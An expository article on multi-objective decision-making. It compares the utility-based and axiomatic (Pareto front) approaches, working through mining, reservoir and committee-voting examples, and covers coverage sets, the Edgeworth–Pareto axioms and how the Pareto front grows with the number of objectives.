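# Utility-based and axiomatic approaches to choosing among several objectives

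## Choosing among policies that are scored on several objectives

Multi-objective decision-making is the part of decision theory and optimisation that deals with choices people judge on more than one scale. The operator of a hydroelectric dam, for example, wants to generate electricity, supply water to the farms downstream and prevent floods. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) use this case among others to introduce the subject in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*. Storing water through the winter and spring helps irrigation in the dry months but raises the risk of a flood. An ordinary optimiser needs a single number to maximise, so somebody has to say how much of one good is worth how much of another. Researchers disagree about whether that comparison belongs in the statement of the problem or with the person who later picks from a list of reasonable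 options.

### A mine with four policies

Suppose a company can run a mine in four ways. The ground holds two minerals, and each way of running the mine yields a different average haul over the season, in thousands of tonnes:

| Policy | First mineral | Second mineral |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 4 |
| C | 1 | 8 |
| D | 3 | 3 |

*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2013) describes a mining task with one objective per mineral. The example here uses that setting, with figures chosen only to keep the arithmetic easy.

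A *policy* is a rule that specifies what to do in every situation that may come up. For example, a policy might keep the machines at the northern site until the seam thins out and then move them south. A one-off choice is the simplest kind of policy. The *value vector* of a policy lists its expected total on each objective, so the value vector of A is (8,1). "Expected" means averaged over chance, so any particular season may turn out better or worse.

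Any two numbers are either equal or one is larger, but two lists of numbers often can't be ranked, because each may be larger in a different entry. Policy A yields four thousand tonnes more of the first mineral than B and three thousand fewer of the second, and the table doesn't show whether that is a good trade. Mathematicians call an ordering that leaves some pairs unranked *partial*. The four policies form six pairs, and the figures alone rank only B and D, because B yields more of both minerals.

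That one comparison is an instance of *Pareto dominance*, which takes its name from the Italian economist and engineer Vilfredo Pareto (1848–1923). One value vector dominates another when it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one:

$$\mathbf{V} \succ_P \mathbf{V}' \iff V_i \ge V'_i \text{ for every } i, \text{ and } V_i > V'_i \text{ for at least one } i.$$

B dominates D because 4 is more than 3 on both counts. A does not dominate D, for all its 8 thousand tonnes of the first mineral, since it yields only 1 of the second where D yields 3. The same goes for C with the minerals swapped. The *Pareto front* consists of all policies whose value vectors no other available policy dominates, and in the mine these are A, B and C. (Usage varies a little. Some authors keep "front" for the vectors and call the policies behind them the Pareto set.)

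The word "available" matters in that definition, as an example from *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (Emmerich and Deutz, 2025) shows. A buyer compares four cars on price and top speed. The Beetle costs 3,000 euros and reaches 120 km/h, the BMW costs 50,000 and reaches 210, the Ferrari costs 100,000 and reaches 232, and the Lincoln limousine costs 60,000 and reaches 130. The BMW is cheaper and faster than the Lincoln, so only the other three cars form the front. The Lincoln can join the front without any change to the car itself. If the buyer also cares about length, the Lincoln joins because it is the longest of the four, at eight metres. If the buyer instead refuses to own a silver car, the BMW drops out because it is silver, and the Lincoln joins the front.

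The same happens with the mine. If the company loses access to the site that B depends on, D joins A and C on the front. Being on the front is therefore fairly weak evidence that a policy is good. Adding objectives also makes it easier for a policy to be on the front because, exact ties aside, the policies already there stay and others may join them.

The company could also toss a fair coin at the start of the season and follow A throughout if it lands heads, or C if it lands tails. A policy that picks one of several policies at random at the start and then follows it is a *mixture policy*. This one is equally likely to yield (8,1) or (1,8), so its average yield is (4.5,4.5). Mixture policies will matter later, but for now the company has to choose one of A, B, C and D outright.

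### Turning a vector into one number

A *scalarisation function* turns a vector of objective scores into one number to maximise. Much of the later literature, including Hayes and colleagues, calls it the utility function. Because it gives each policy a single number, any two policies can be compared, including pairs that the score vectors alone left unranked.

The most common kind is the *weighted sum*. Each objective gets a weight, the weights are positive and add up to 1, and the score of a policy with value vector **V** is

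$$f(\mathbf{V}) = w_1 V_1 + w_2 V_2 + \dots + w_n V_n.$$

For a mine, the weights can be read as market prices, scaled to add up to 1. If the weights are 0.7 for the first mineral and 0.3 for the second, A scores 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 1 = 5.9, B scores 4, C scores 3.1 and D scores 3, so the company should follow A. If the two prices are swapped, C scores highest, with 5.9. Roijers and colleagues chose mining because prices change from day to day, so a company can work out how much of each mineral each policy would yield well before it knows what the minerals will sell for.

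Some owners don't add the two amounts. The same paper describes one who prefers the site that yields both minerals, partly to keep clients with different interests happy, even though the total haul there is smaller. Such an owner might multiply the amounts instead, which gives A and C 8 each, B 16, and D 9. B comes first, as intended, and D comes second, ahead of A and C, even though they are on the front and D is not. So a policy off the front can beat some of the policies on it, but it can't beat the policy that dominates it if the owner always wants more of each mineral.

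A scalarisation function that meets this last condition is called *strictly increasing*. Its score rises whenever one objective improves and none gets worse. Weighted sums with positive weights are strictly increasing, and so is multiplication as long as both amounts are above zero. Taking the smaller of the two amounts is not, because going from (4,4) to (5,4) leaves the score at 4, although the score never falls when an objective improves. A weighted sum can also stay the same when an objective improves if one of the weights is zero. *On Generalization Across Environments In Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Teoh, Varakantham and Vamplew, 2025) allows zero weights, while Roijers and colleagues do not. If a function is not strictly increasing, a policy can tie with another policy that dominates it.

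Every strictly increasing function ranks B above D, so the company can drop D even if all it knows about its trade-offs is that its function is strictly increasing. Roijers and colleagues consider this condition very mild, and say it is hard to think of a function that violates it without a highly unnatural notion of reward. The condition does not help the company choose among A, B and C.

### Decisions that unfold over time

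Most of the literature on this subject deals with chains of decisions, and its standard model is the *multi-objective Markov decision process*, which Teoh and colleagues trace to a 1982 paper by White. The process moves through states, such as where the machines stand and how much of each seam is left. In each state the decision maker takes an action, and the state and action together fix the odds of what the next state will be. Each step also pays a reward vector with one number per objective, here the tonnes of each mineral that came up that week. A discount factor γ, at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards count for less. The value vector of a policy π is then

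$$\mathbf{V}^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\, \mathbf{r}_1 + \gamma\, \mathbf{r}_2 + \gamma^2\, \mathbf{r}_3 + \cdots \right],$$

where **r**<sub>1</sub> is the reward vector from the first step, **r**<sub>2</sub> the one from the second, and so on without end. The symbol 𝔼 with its subscript π stands for the average, for a decision maker who follows π, over everything left to chance, including the starting state. With γ = 0.5, a policy that digs (2,0) in the first week, (0,4) in the second and nothing after that has the value vector (2,0) + 0.5 × (0,4) = (2,2). The ordinary Markov decision process, the workhorse of planning and of reinforcement learning (in which a system learns a policy by trial and error), has the same formula with single numbers in place of the lists.

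In the ordinary model with discounted rewards, the best attainable value is unique, and solving the problem means finding a policy that reaches it. When rewards are lists of numbers, the model gives only a value vector for each policy. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, point out that knowing these vectors is not enough to say which policy to prefer. They add that choosing also requires a scalarisation function and a decision about whether to apply it to the rewards of each step, the total from a whole run, or the average over many runs.

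### Preferences before, during or after the search

Operations researchers had faced this difficulty for decades, and they sorted their methods by when the decision maker states a preference. Hwang and Masud's 1979 survey book, *Multiple Objective Decision Making*, used four groups, in which the decision maker states a preference before the search, during it, after it, or never. Hwang, Paidy and colleagues (1980), in *Mathematical programming with multiple objectives*, sorted about two dozen methods into the same groups and ran one or two from each on a common numerical example. Evans (1984), in *An Overview of Techniques for Solving Multiobjective Mathematical Programs*, used the first three groups and gave most of the space to methods in which the decision maker states a preference during or after the search, because most recent research was on those methods.

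In the mining example, the company can state its preference before the search by giving the analyst the weights 0.7 and 0.3, and it gets back policy A. It can instead wait until after the search, when it receives A, B and C with their figures and picks one. It can also express its preference during the search. The analyst might propose B, learn that the company would give up some of the second mineral for more of the first, and come back with A.

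Methods in the fourth group aim to choose a policy without asking anyone for their preferences. A typical method seeks a neutral compromise by taking the best attainable value on each objective separately and returning the policy closest to that ideal point. For the mine, the ideal point is (8,8), which no policy reaches. A falls short of it by 0 and 7, B by 4 and 4, and C by 7 and 0. B is closest in straight-line distance, at about 5.7 against 7 for the other two. But if the analyst adds the shortfalls instead, A and C miss by 7 and B by 8, so B is the furthest away. The result depends on the distance measure, which is itself a scalarisation function and so introduces a preference that nobody stated.

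Sorting methods by timing still doesn't settle which policies the analyst should list, and on what grounds, when the decision maker chooses afterwards. Emmerich and Deutz give the usual answer in optimisation, which is to find the Pareto front first and then let the decision maker weigh the trade-offs within it, often over several rounds.

### How the two approaches got their names

The debate over which set of policies counts as the solution has been framed in its present terms since 2013. The *utility-based approach* treats the scalarisation function as part of the problem, even when it cannot be written down, and derives the set of policies worth offering from what is known about the function and which policies the decision maker allows. The *axiomatic approach* assumes from the start that the Pareto front is the right solution and leaves the trade-offs to whoever later chooses a policy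 from it.

Both names come from the survey by Roijers and colleagues, who used "utility-based" for their own position and "axiomatic" for that of "many other multi-objective papers". Their example of the latter was a survey of multi-objective reinforcement learning by Liu, Xu and Hu, also from 2013. The label "axiomatic" can mislead, because elsewhere in decision theory an axiomatic theory derives a rule of choice from conditions on rational preference. Here the word refers to a single axiom, that the solution is the Pareto front.

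*MOMAland* (2024), a set of benchmark problems for several learning agents with several objectives each, still treats the utility-based and axiomatic approaches as the main ones in its literature. *Pareto Set Learning for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) says the field's goal is often a good approximation of the Pareto front, so Hayes and colleagues were premature in writing of the "earlier" axiomatic approach as if it were on its way out. Teoh and colleagues call the utility-based approach the more prevalent of the two, but they based their main measure for comparing learning algorithms on the Pareto front, because specifying a meaningful scalarisation function in advance is often infeasible for a benchmark task.

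## The utility-based approach and its premises

Roijers and colleagues defend the utility-based approach by starting from the moment when somebody has to act. Applied to the mine, their argument has four steps:

1. The company will run the mine in one way this season. However many policies the analyst lists, the company carries out one of them.
2. Whoever picks that policy collapses its value vector to a single number, using a scalarisation function. This may happen on paper or only in the manager's head, but it happens.
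3. The function is part of what the company is trying to maximise, so it is part of the problem.
4. The analyst has therefore solved the problem on finding a set of policies that contains a best one for every function the company might have.

The claim that the company carries out one policy excludes little, because a coin toss between A and C counts as one policy, and so does a plan to move the machines whenever prices change.

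The approach depends much more on the claim that every choice applies a function. In *Thinking in Trade-Offs*, Röpke (2026) assumes only that a decision maker who is shown some options chooses according to an underlying function, which nobody has to know or have access to. Röpke's example is a traffic light with two settings. One delays the average vehicle by ten minutes and scores 9 out of 10 for safety, and the other delays it by eight minutes and scores 7. With a weight of 0.3 on delay (counted as negative) and 0.7 on safety, the slower setting has the higher utility, 3.3 to 2.5. But it has the higher utility for any safety weight above 0.5, so a planner who picks it reveals a range for the weights, not their exact values. Critics dispute both that people's choices follow such a function and that the function belongs in the problem.

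If the argument holds up to that point, then whichever function the company turns out to have, it loses nothing by choosing from the analyst's set instead of from all possible policies, provided it picks correctly.

### The undominated set and the coverage set

The *admissible family*, written 𝓕 here, is the set of scalarisation functions that the decision maker might have, given what is known. Let Π be the set of policies that the decision maker allows. The *undominated set* contains every policy that is optimal for at least one function in the family:

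$$U(\Pi) = \{\pi \in \Pi : \text{for some } f \in \mathcal{F},\; f(\mathbf{V}^{\pi}) \ge f(\mathbf{V}^{\pi'}) \text{ for all } \pi' \in \Pi\}.$$

A *coverage set* is a subset C of the undominated set that still holds an optimal policy for every function in the family:

$$C \subseteq U(\Pi) \;\text{ and, for every } f \in \mathcal{F}, \text{ some } \pi \in C \text{ has } f(\mathbf{V}^{\pi}) \ge f(\mathbf{V}^{\pi'}) \text{ for all } \pi' \in \Pi.$$

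Roijers and colleagues wrote these definitions for a single formula with unknown weights. Hayes and colleagues let them range over functions of any form.

A coverage set can be much smaller than the undominated set because of ties. Suppose the mining company will score policies by a weighted sum with a weight of 0.7, 0.5 or 0.3 on the first mineral, so the family has three members. As before, policy A is best at 0.7 and policy C at 0.3. At 0.5 they tie at 4.5, ahead of B with 4 and D with 3. If the company allows coin tosses, every mixture of A and C also scores 4.5 at equal weights, whatever the odds. So the undominated set contains infinitely many policies, but A and C alone form a coverage set.

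Duplicates have the same effect. If the company can work the same seams in a different order and end up with A's value vector, the undominated set includes both versions, but a coverage set needs only one. So there is only one undominated set but often several coverage sets. Ideally an algorithm would return the smallest coverage set, though Roijers and colleagues warn that finding it may be harder than finding one that omits only some of the surplus.

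Policy B is in neither set, although it is on the Pareto front. If the company might multiply the two amounts instead of adding them, the family gains a fourth function. B is best on this function and enters both sets if the company rules out coin tosses. If the company allows them, a fair coin toss between A and C scores 4.5 × 4.5 = 20.25 against 16 for B, so B stays out. The solution therefore depends on both the family and the allowed policies. It also fails if the family is too narrow. An owner who multiplies the amounts, bars coin tosses and receives only A and C from the analyst gets 8, when B would have given 16.

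Researchers can also use coverage in this sense to find faults in learning systems. *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies policies that should offer different trade-offs for different weights but end up offering the same one for nearly all weights. The paper counts a set of weights as abandoned when the policy achieves less than 90% of a baseline's score for those weights.

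### What "part of the problem" means

On the utility-based view, a full statement of the problem includes the decision process with its rewards, the allowed policies and the admissible family of utility functions. The family may contain one function, as when a contract fixes the price of both minerals, or every strictly increasing function. Nobody has to be able to write down the decision maker's actual function.

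Some recent work includes the family in the formal definition of the problem. Zhang, Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Using Routed Ensembles and Trajectory Attribution*, add a space of possible weights to the usual multi-objective Markov decision process, along with an operator that turns a vector into one number for given weights. They mostly use weighted sums. *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (2026) defines the process without these two items and states that a central goal is to find a set of policies that together reach every value vector on the Pareto front. If the company learns that the first mineral will certainly have a weight above 0.5, the problem changes under Zhang and colleagues' definition, and A alone solves it. Under the other definition, the problem stays the same.

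Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning*, draw the line between rewards, which define the environment, and utility, which defines the outcome somebody wants. They argue that this separation is useful even with a single objective. In their example, a mining company has promised customers a certain amount and can either work as usual or gamble on exploratory digging. Its score for a total haul R is

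$$u_h(R) = d\,R - c(R)\,(p + h),$$

where d is the price per unit, p is the penalty for breaking the contract, and c(R) is 1 if the haul is too small to meet the contract and 0 otherwise. The remaining quantity, h, is the cost of the damage to the company's reputation, which is hard to estimate. Each value of h gives a different function, and together they form the family.

Some invented figures show what the company gains from this. Suppose a thousand tonnes sells for 1 million dollars, the contract is for five thousand tonnes, and the penalty for breaking it is 1 million. Working as usual yields six thousand tonnes for certain, while exploratory digging yields either fourteen thousand or two thousand with equal chances. The first policy is then worth 6 million. The second is worth 8 million on average, minus half of (1 + h) million, because it breaks the contract half the time. Digging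 is better if h is below 3 and worse if h is above 3. The managers may not know how to price their reputation, but to choose between these policies they only have to judge whether it is worth more than 3 million.

### When the function becomes known

In their 2013 survey, Roijers and colleagues describe three scenarios in which converting a multi-objective problem into a single-objective one is impossible, impractical or unwise. They were answering the objection that nobody needs multi-objective methods. The objection rests on the computer scientist Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis*, which is that any goal can be expressed as maximising the expected total of a single numerical reward. If the hypothesis is true, an analyst could convert every multi-objective problem by choosing a scalarisation function and then building a single-objective decision process whose expected total reward always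 equals the scalarised value.

In the *unknown weights* scenario, the utility function becomes known too late for planning. Suppose a city wants to cut both travel times and pollution. Economists can price the lost working hours, and the city pays for pollution with credits whose price changes daily. Computing a new transport plan every morning may take too long, so the city computes a coverage set in advance and looks up the best plan in it once it knows the day's price.

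In the *decision support* scenario, nobody ever writes the function down. For example, a new train line would speed up travel but block a beautiful view, and the people deciding may be a committee whose members want different things. An economist could estimate the value of the view from the fall in house prices. Roijers and colleagues accept that this is possible in principle, but argue that weighing hypothetical trade-offs can be much harder than choosing among actual alternatives, and that decision analysts usually present the alternatives first for this reason. The computation is the same as with unknown weights, but afterwards people inspect the set and choose from it informally.

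The usual alternative is for an engineer to guess a reward function, look at the resulting behaviour and adjust the rewards until it seems acceptable. Hayes and colleagues object that this tries only a few of the possible functions, and that it leaves engineers to make trade-offs that someone else, such as a government, should make. They cite two studies on engaging a wet clutch quickly and smoothly. The first used a single reward that combined both aims and got acceptable results. The second tried several functions with various settings, and some of the resulting policies were better than those of the first study. This is only one case, but it shows that engineers can settle for an acceptable policy when better ones are available.

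In the *known weights* scenario, the decision maker knows the function before the search begins and needs only one policy. The difficulty is building the ordinary decision process.

Hayes and colleagues added three scenarios in which preferences emerge or change along the way:

- **Interactive decision support.** The system learns about the user while it learns about the environment. A traveller who can't say how much comfort is worth can still rank a few proposed journeys, and the system narrows the family with each answer until it can settle on one policy.
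- **Dynamic utility function.** The function changes over time, as when a new government takes over a programme of military purchases that runs for more than a decade. With a coverage set already computed, it can switch policies without waiting for a new search.
- **Review and adjust.** The user picks a policy from a set, reviews it before it runs and may pick another. The review can also change the objectives. Planners who treat a city's pollution as one objective may notice that their traffic policies leave high levels around a school, and split the objective in two.

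### Why a known function can still be hard to use

If the known function is a weighted sum, conversion is easy. The company applies the weights to each week's reward vector and adds up the weekly scores, which gives the same total as adding the vectors first and then applying the weights. An ordinary planning method can then maximise this total.

Other functions lack this property, which is called *additivity*. Roijers and colleagues show this with the Tchebycheff function, which scores a vector by how far it is from an optimistic target **p**:

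$$\psi(\mathbf{V}) = -\max_i w_i\,|p_i - V_i| \;-\; \varepsilon \sum_i w_i\,|p_i - V_i|.$$

The first term is the largest weighted shortfall. The second is the sum of all the weighted shortfalls multiplied by a very small number, ε, so that the score improves whenever any of them shrinks. In their example, the target is (3,3), both weights are 0.5, ε is 0.01 and there is no discounting. The first step gives a reward of (0,3) and the second gives (3,0). The total is (3,3), which meets the target and scores 0. When the steps are scored separately, each has a weighted shortfall of 1.5 on one objective and none on the other, so each scores −1.5 − 0.015 = −1.515. These two scores add up to −3.03.

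This discrepancy can lead a planner to the wrong policy. Suppose another policy yields (1,1) at both steps. Its total of (2,2) is worse on both objectives than the first policy's total, and scores −0.51. But each of its steps scores −1.02, and their sum of −2.04 is higher than the first policy's −3.03. A planner that maximised the sum of the step scores would therefore choose the worse policy.

For some problems, the sum of step scores is still the right quantity. Mertens and colleagues treat it as a separate criterion, suited to effects that occur at once. For example, the risk of injury in a car rises more than proportionally with the force of an impact, so many light bumps do not add up to one severe crash. The criterion does not suit a company that cares about its total for the season.

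The loss of additivity matters because standard methods for planning and learning rely on the *Bellman equation*. This equation expresses the value of a state as the next reward plus the discounted value of what follows, so a planner can choose the best action without considering earlier rewards. With a nonlinear function, earlier rewards can change which action is best. Suppose a decision maker scores each finished run by the smaller of its two totals, and the last action can give a reward of either (4,4) or (0,5). After earlier rewards of (3,3), the first option is better, because it brings the totals to (7,7) for a score of 7, while the second brings them to (3,8) for a score of 3. After earlier rewards of (5,0), the second is better, because it brings the totals to (5,5) for a score of 5, while the first brings them to (9,4) for a score of 4.

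A planner can restore the missing information by adding the rewards collected so far to the state. But this can multiply the number of states until the problem is too large to solve, so Roijers and colleagues conclude that special methods may be worth using even when the function is fully known.

### Five steps, applied to a reservoir

Hayes and colleagues turn the approach into a five-step procedure and work through a simplified version of the reservoir problem. Their model tracks how much water is behind a dam, and at each time step the operator decides how much to release. It keeps two of the objectives, avoiding floods upstream and meeting the demand for water. On average, too little water flows in to meet that demand.

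The procedure begins by collecting whatever is known about the decision maker's utility function, including whether the decision maker cares about the average over many runs or the outcome of each one. If both objectives were goods with market prices, the family of possible functions would usually consist of weighted sums. For the reservoir, Hayes and colleagues assume only that doing better on an objective never lowers utility.

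The analyst must also decide which policies to allow, and can do so at the same time. The example allows only deterministic policies, which involve no random choice. Hayes and colleagues argue elsewhere in the guide that nobody should consider a policy with some chance of opening the gates and draining the whole reservoir, however good its other outcomes.

The analyst uses these two answers to determine what kind of solution to look for. Here it is a Pareto coverage set, a subset of the Pareto front that keeps one policy for each distinct value vector. Each policy may change over time. The utility-based approach leads to the Pareto front in this case because very little is known about the utility function and random policies are not allowed.

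The fourth step is to choose an algorithm that finds such a set. Hayes and colleagues used an evolutionary method in which each policy is a small neural network with randomly drawn parameters. In each round, the method drew 50 policies, ran each one ten times, and shifted the odds for the next draw towards policies that were non-dominated and far from their neighbours. After 30 rounds it had found 11 non-dominated solutions, and 48 of the 50 policies were reasonably close to the front these formed. They also ran a single-objective version 30 times, each time with a different randomly drawn weighted sum, and most of the results clustered around one trade-off. The comparison is somewhat uneven, since only the first method favoured policies that were far apart.

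Finally, the decision maker needs a way to choose. A local council could compare 11 pairs of figures directly. For larger sets, Hayes and colleagues point to methods that estimate the utility function from the user's comparisons of policies. They also warn that a learning algorithm's value vectors are only estimates. The council might pass over the best policy because its estimate was too low, or choose another because its estimate was too high. They therefore recommend testing every policy in the set separately and thoroughly before anyone chooses.

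## The axiomatic approach and the case for the Pareto front

The council in the reservoir example ended up with 11 non-dominated policies to choose from. An engineer might well have produced the same list without asking about the council's utility function. The axiomatic approach makes that question unnecessary by taking the Pareto front as the solution from the start. In the mine example, without coin tosses, the solution is A, B and C, whoever owns the company and whatever the minerals sell for.

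People who work this way rarely call the assumption an axiom, and in optimisation they usually present it as a procedure. The conference tutorial *Evolutionary Multi-Objective Optimization (EMO)* (Deb, 2007) calls the procedure "ideal" and divides it into two steps, finding a set of Pareto-optimal solutions and then choosing one. *Recent Developments in Evolutionary Multi-Objective Optimization* (Deb, 2010) adds that the choice draws on "higher-level information". Whoever makes the choice, the search aims for solutions that lie on the front and cover its whole range.

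Miettinen notes in *A Posteriori Methods* that methods in which the decision maker chooses after the search could also be called methods for generating Pareto-optimal solutions. The two names fit the same methods only if the decision maker ought to see the Pareto front, or part of it.

### What the front does without

An analyst finds the front by comparing policies one objective at a time, so the units don't matter. They do matter for a weighted sum, which adds tonnes of one mineral to tonnes of another. With equal weights, A and C tie for first place. If the analyst records the first mineral in hundreds of tonnes instead of thousands, A becomes (80,1) and scores 40.5, while B scores 22 and C scores 9. The front is still A, B and C. The analyst can correct the weighted sum by adjusting the weights, but only if they know what a unit of each mineral is worth.

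Baskov and Noghin (2021), in *The Edgeworth–Pareto Principle in the Case of a Type-2 Fuzzy Preference Relation*, point out that the principle of choosing from the front applies even when a scale only puts the options in order. For example, an inspector might grade damage to the landscape as slight, moderate or severe. But when a policy's results are uncertain, its value vector is an average, and nobody can average "slight" and "severe" without deciding how far apart they are. Each objective then needs its own numerical scale, although the objectives still don't need a common one.

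Because the front doesn't depend on the chooser, an analyst only has to compute it once. Three partners who disagree about the two minerals can use the same list, and so can whoever buys the company next year. Deb's tutorial says that decision-making becomes "easier and less subjective" as a result. It is plausibly easier when the list is short, but only the search seems less subjective, since whoever takes A over B still makes a personal trade-off, and somebody had to decide what would count as an objective. The procedure does have the separate advantage of bringing that trade-off into the open after the figures are known.

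Another reason for wanting many solutions, according to Deb, is that an analyst can study what they have in common. If A, B and C all begin with the northern seam, the company can start digging there while the partners debate which one to choose. The company could not learn this from a single optimal policy, because it could not tell which of the policy's features depend on the weights.

Another argument is that people judge actual alternatives better than hypothetical trade-offs. Roijers and colleagues also use it to defend the utility-based approach, so it can't decide between the two. It supports showing people policies before asking what they want, but A and C without B would also be actual alternatives. The reason to show the whole front is that a superfluous policy only takes the decision maker some time to read, whereas nobody can choose a policy that the analyst left out. An analyst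 who knows almost nothing about the decision maker therefore has good reason to include every policy that is not dominated.

### Assuming the front and deriving it

The mathematician V. D. Noghin uses "axiomatic" to mean nearly the opposite of what Roijers and colleagues mean. In *Generalized Edgeworth–Pareto Principle* (2015), Noghin calls it "naive" to assume that the best choice always lies on the front, because this is not evident enough to be an axiom. Baskov and Noghin compare this approach to naive set theory, which has no axioms, so it is unclear where it can be used safely. Noghin's axiomatic version, first published in 2002, starts from conditions on how a person chooses and derives from them that the choice must lie on the front.

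Let Y be the set of available value vectors and C(Y) the set of those that the decision maker would choose from Y. Noghin considers it hopeless to define C(Y) exactly and looks for a set that must contain it. Write **y** ≻ **y**′ if the decision maker, offered only these two vectors, takes **y** and leaves **y**′. For any two vectors in Y, the axioms are

$$\text{Pareto axiom:}\quad \mathbf{y} \succ_P \mathbf{y}' \;\Rightarrow\; \mathbf{y} \succ \mathbf{y}'$$

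$$\text{Exclusion axiom:}\quad \mathbf{y} \succ \mathbf{y}' \;\Rightarrow\; \mathbf{y}' \notin C(Y)$$

Under the Pareto axiom, if one vector dominates another, a decision maker choosing between the two picks the dominating one. Under the exclusion axiom, if a decision maker rejects a vector when choosing between it and one other, they also do not choose it from any larger set that contains both.

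The proof takes two steps. B dominates D, so the company would take B if offered only these two. D loses to B in that comparison, so the company doesn't choose D from the four policies either. The same reasoning applies to every vector that is off the front. If P(Y) is the set of undominated vectors, then

$$C(Y) \subseteq P(Y).$$

This is the *Edgeworth–Pareto principle*, named after Pareto and the economist Francis Edgeworth.

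*The majority preference relation based on cone preference relations of the decision makers* (Zakharov, 2014) sets out an earlier version of the theory, which reaches the same result from a longer list of assumptions. It assumes that the decision maker prefers more of any one objective when the others stay the same, and that the preference is *transitive*, meaning that if **x** beats **y** and **y** beats **z**, then **x** beats **z**. This version compares B with D by using the vector (4,3). The company prefers (4,3) to (3,3) because it has more of the first mineral, and (4,4) to (4,3) because it has more of the second, so by transitivity it prefers (4,4) to (3,3). No policy in the mine yields (4,3), so the theory has to assume that the company has preferences about unattainable vectors. Baskov and Noghin report that transitivity later turned out to be unnecessary. Without it, however, the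 theory has to assume, as the Pareto axiom, what transitivity had helped to prove.

Zakharov then requires preferences to stay the same when both vectors are multiplied by the same positive number or have the same vector added to them. The principle doesn't need this condition, and the owner who multiplies the two amounts violates it. This owner prefers B to A, by 16 to 8, but prefers A once a hundred thousand tonnes of each mineral are added to both policies, by 108 × 101 = 10,908 to 104 × 104 = 10,816. The owner still satisfies Noghin's two axioms. The extra condition is useful for narrowing the front later, but it is a much stronger claim about people than those axioms are.

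Noghin's result is weaker than the assumption that Roijers and colleagues criticise. It rules out D but does not justify offering all of A, B and C, because a company that is certain to choose A satisfies both axioms. To conclude that the whole front is the solution, and not just that the choice lies on it, we must also assume that nothing known about the decision maker rules out any policy on the front. This assumption holds if the admissible family contains every strictly increasing function, but it can fail if the family is smaller.

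### Which axiom a critic could reject

Noghin notes that the two axioms form a minimal set, because the principle can fail if either is dropped. Anyone who chooses a policy off the front breaks at least one of them. Baskov and Noghin mention methods that accept "satisfactory" solutions, some of which are off the front. For example, a manager who stops at the first policy with at least three thousand tonnes of each mineral may take D while B is still on the list.

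Of the two, Noghin singles out the exclusion axiom as natural but not universal. Committees can break it without any member being unreasonable. Noghin allows ≻ to stand for the preference of a group, so suppose three partners vote on the four policies, and each ranks them by a sensible rule:

| Partner | Rule | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Multiplies the amounts, breaks ties by the second mineral | B, D, C, A |
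| 2 | Looks only at the first mineral | A, B, D, C |
| 3 | Weighted sum, 0.45 on the first mineral and 0.55 on the second | C, A, B, D |

They vote on two policies at a time, and the winner faces the next. A beats B with the votes of partners 2 and 3. C then beats A with the votes of partners 1 and 3, and D beats C with the votes of partners 1 and 2. The company adopts D, although all three partners prefer B. The Pareto axiom holds, since B wins unanimously in a direct vote against D. The exclusion axiom fails because the outcome depends on the order of the votes.

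A single decision maker who maximises a function can't violate the exclusion axiom. If B scores higher than D, then D never has the highest score in a set that includes B. The axiom also follows from a more general condition in the theory of choice, the *Chernoff axiom*. *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions* (2025) states this condition for a growing set of options: any old option that is still chosen after new ones are added must also have been chosen before. So supporters of the utility-based approach have no reason to reject exclusion, and a critic who rejects it also rejects the approach's premise that every choice maximises a function.

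The Pareto axiom fails for a decision maker who doesn't want more of everything. An owner who scores a policy by the smaller of its two amounts might choose (4,4) even when (5,4) is available. For such cases, Noghin has a weaker axiom that requires a preference for **y** over **y**′ only if **y** is better on at least k objectives and equal on the rest. With k = 1, this is the ordinary Pareto axiom. With k equal to the number of objectives, **y** must be better on all of them, and the choice must then lie in the larger set of *weakly* Pareto-optimal vectors, those for which no available vector is better on every objective. The owner who looks at the smaller amount satisfies this version, because that amount always rises when both do. Critics of the Pareto axiom can therefore still use the same form of argument, but they have to consider more policies.

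### How fast the front grows

The main practical complaint about the front is its size. Suppose there are 1,000 policies whose scores on each objective are random, independent and free of ties. With two objectives, line the policies up from best to worst on the first. The policy in place k is undominated only if it has the best second score of the first k policies, and the chance of that is 1/k. The average number of undominated policies among n is therefore

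$$M_2(n) = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{n},$$

which is about 7.5 for n = 1,000. For three objectives, the policy in place k must be undominated among the first k on the other two. An average of M₂(k) of those k policies are, so the chance is M₂(k)/k. The same step works for any number of objectives d above two:

$$M_d(n) = \sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{M_{d-1}(k)}{k}.$$

| Objectives | Average number undominated out of 1,000 |
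|---|---|
| 2 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 29 |
| 4 | 76 |
| 5 | 157 |
| 10 | 765 |

Adding policies increases the number of undominated ones much less than adding objectives does. With two objectives, only about 14 of a million random policies are undominated on average, but with ten objectives, dominance eliminates fewer than a quarter of 1,000 random policies.

Real objectives are seldom independent, and the Pareto front grows when they conflict. *Reduction of the Pareto Set in Multicriteria Economic Problem with CES Functions* (Zakharov, 2018) describes a firm that wants to spend less on labour, spend less on equipment and produce more. Using less of either input always lowers output, so every combination of the two inputs is Pareto-optimal.

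Objectives that move together have the opposite effect. Deb observes that practitioners tend to include every objective they can think of, and that some of these stop conflicting near the front. In one test problem with 50 objectives, a statistical procedure identified 47 as redundant and recovered the correct front from the other three. That problem was a favourable case because the redundancy was built in, but it shows that a long list of objectives does not always produce a huge front.

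Supporters of the Pareto front acknowledge that a large front is hard to choose from. Miettinen lists this difficulty among the drawbacks of choosing after the search, along with the computation needed to find the set. *On Application of Axiomatic Approach to Pareto Set Reduction*, which belongs to Noghin's school, says that in most cases the front is too wide for the decision maker to settle on a final choice directly. The school therefore asks how much of one objective the decision maker would give up for a stated gain in another, and discards policies accordingly. The utility-based approach begins with this kind of information.

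### Finding the front

Picking the undominated policies out of a list takes fairly little computation. According to Deb, the work for two or three objectives grows only slightly faster than the length of the list. But policies rarely come as a list. A process with 20 states and three actions in each has 3²⁰ (about 3.5 billion) deterministic policies, even counting only those that ignore the past.

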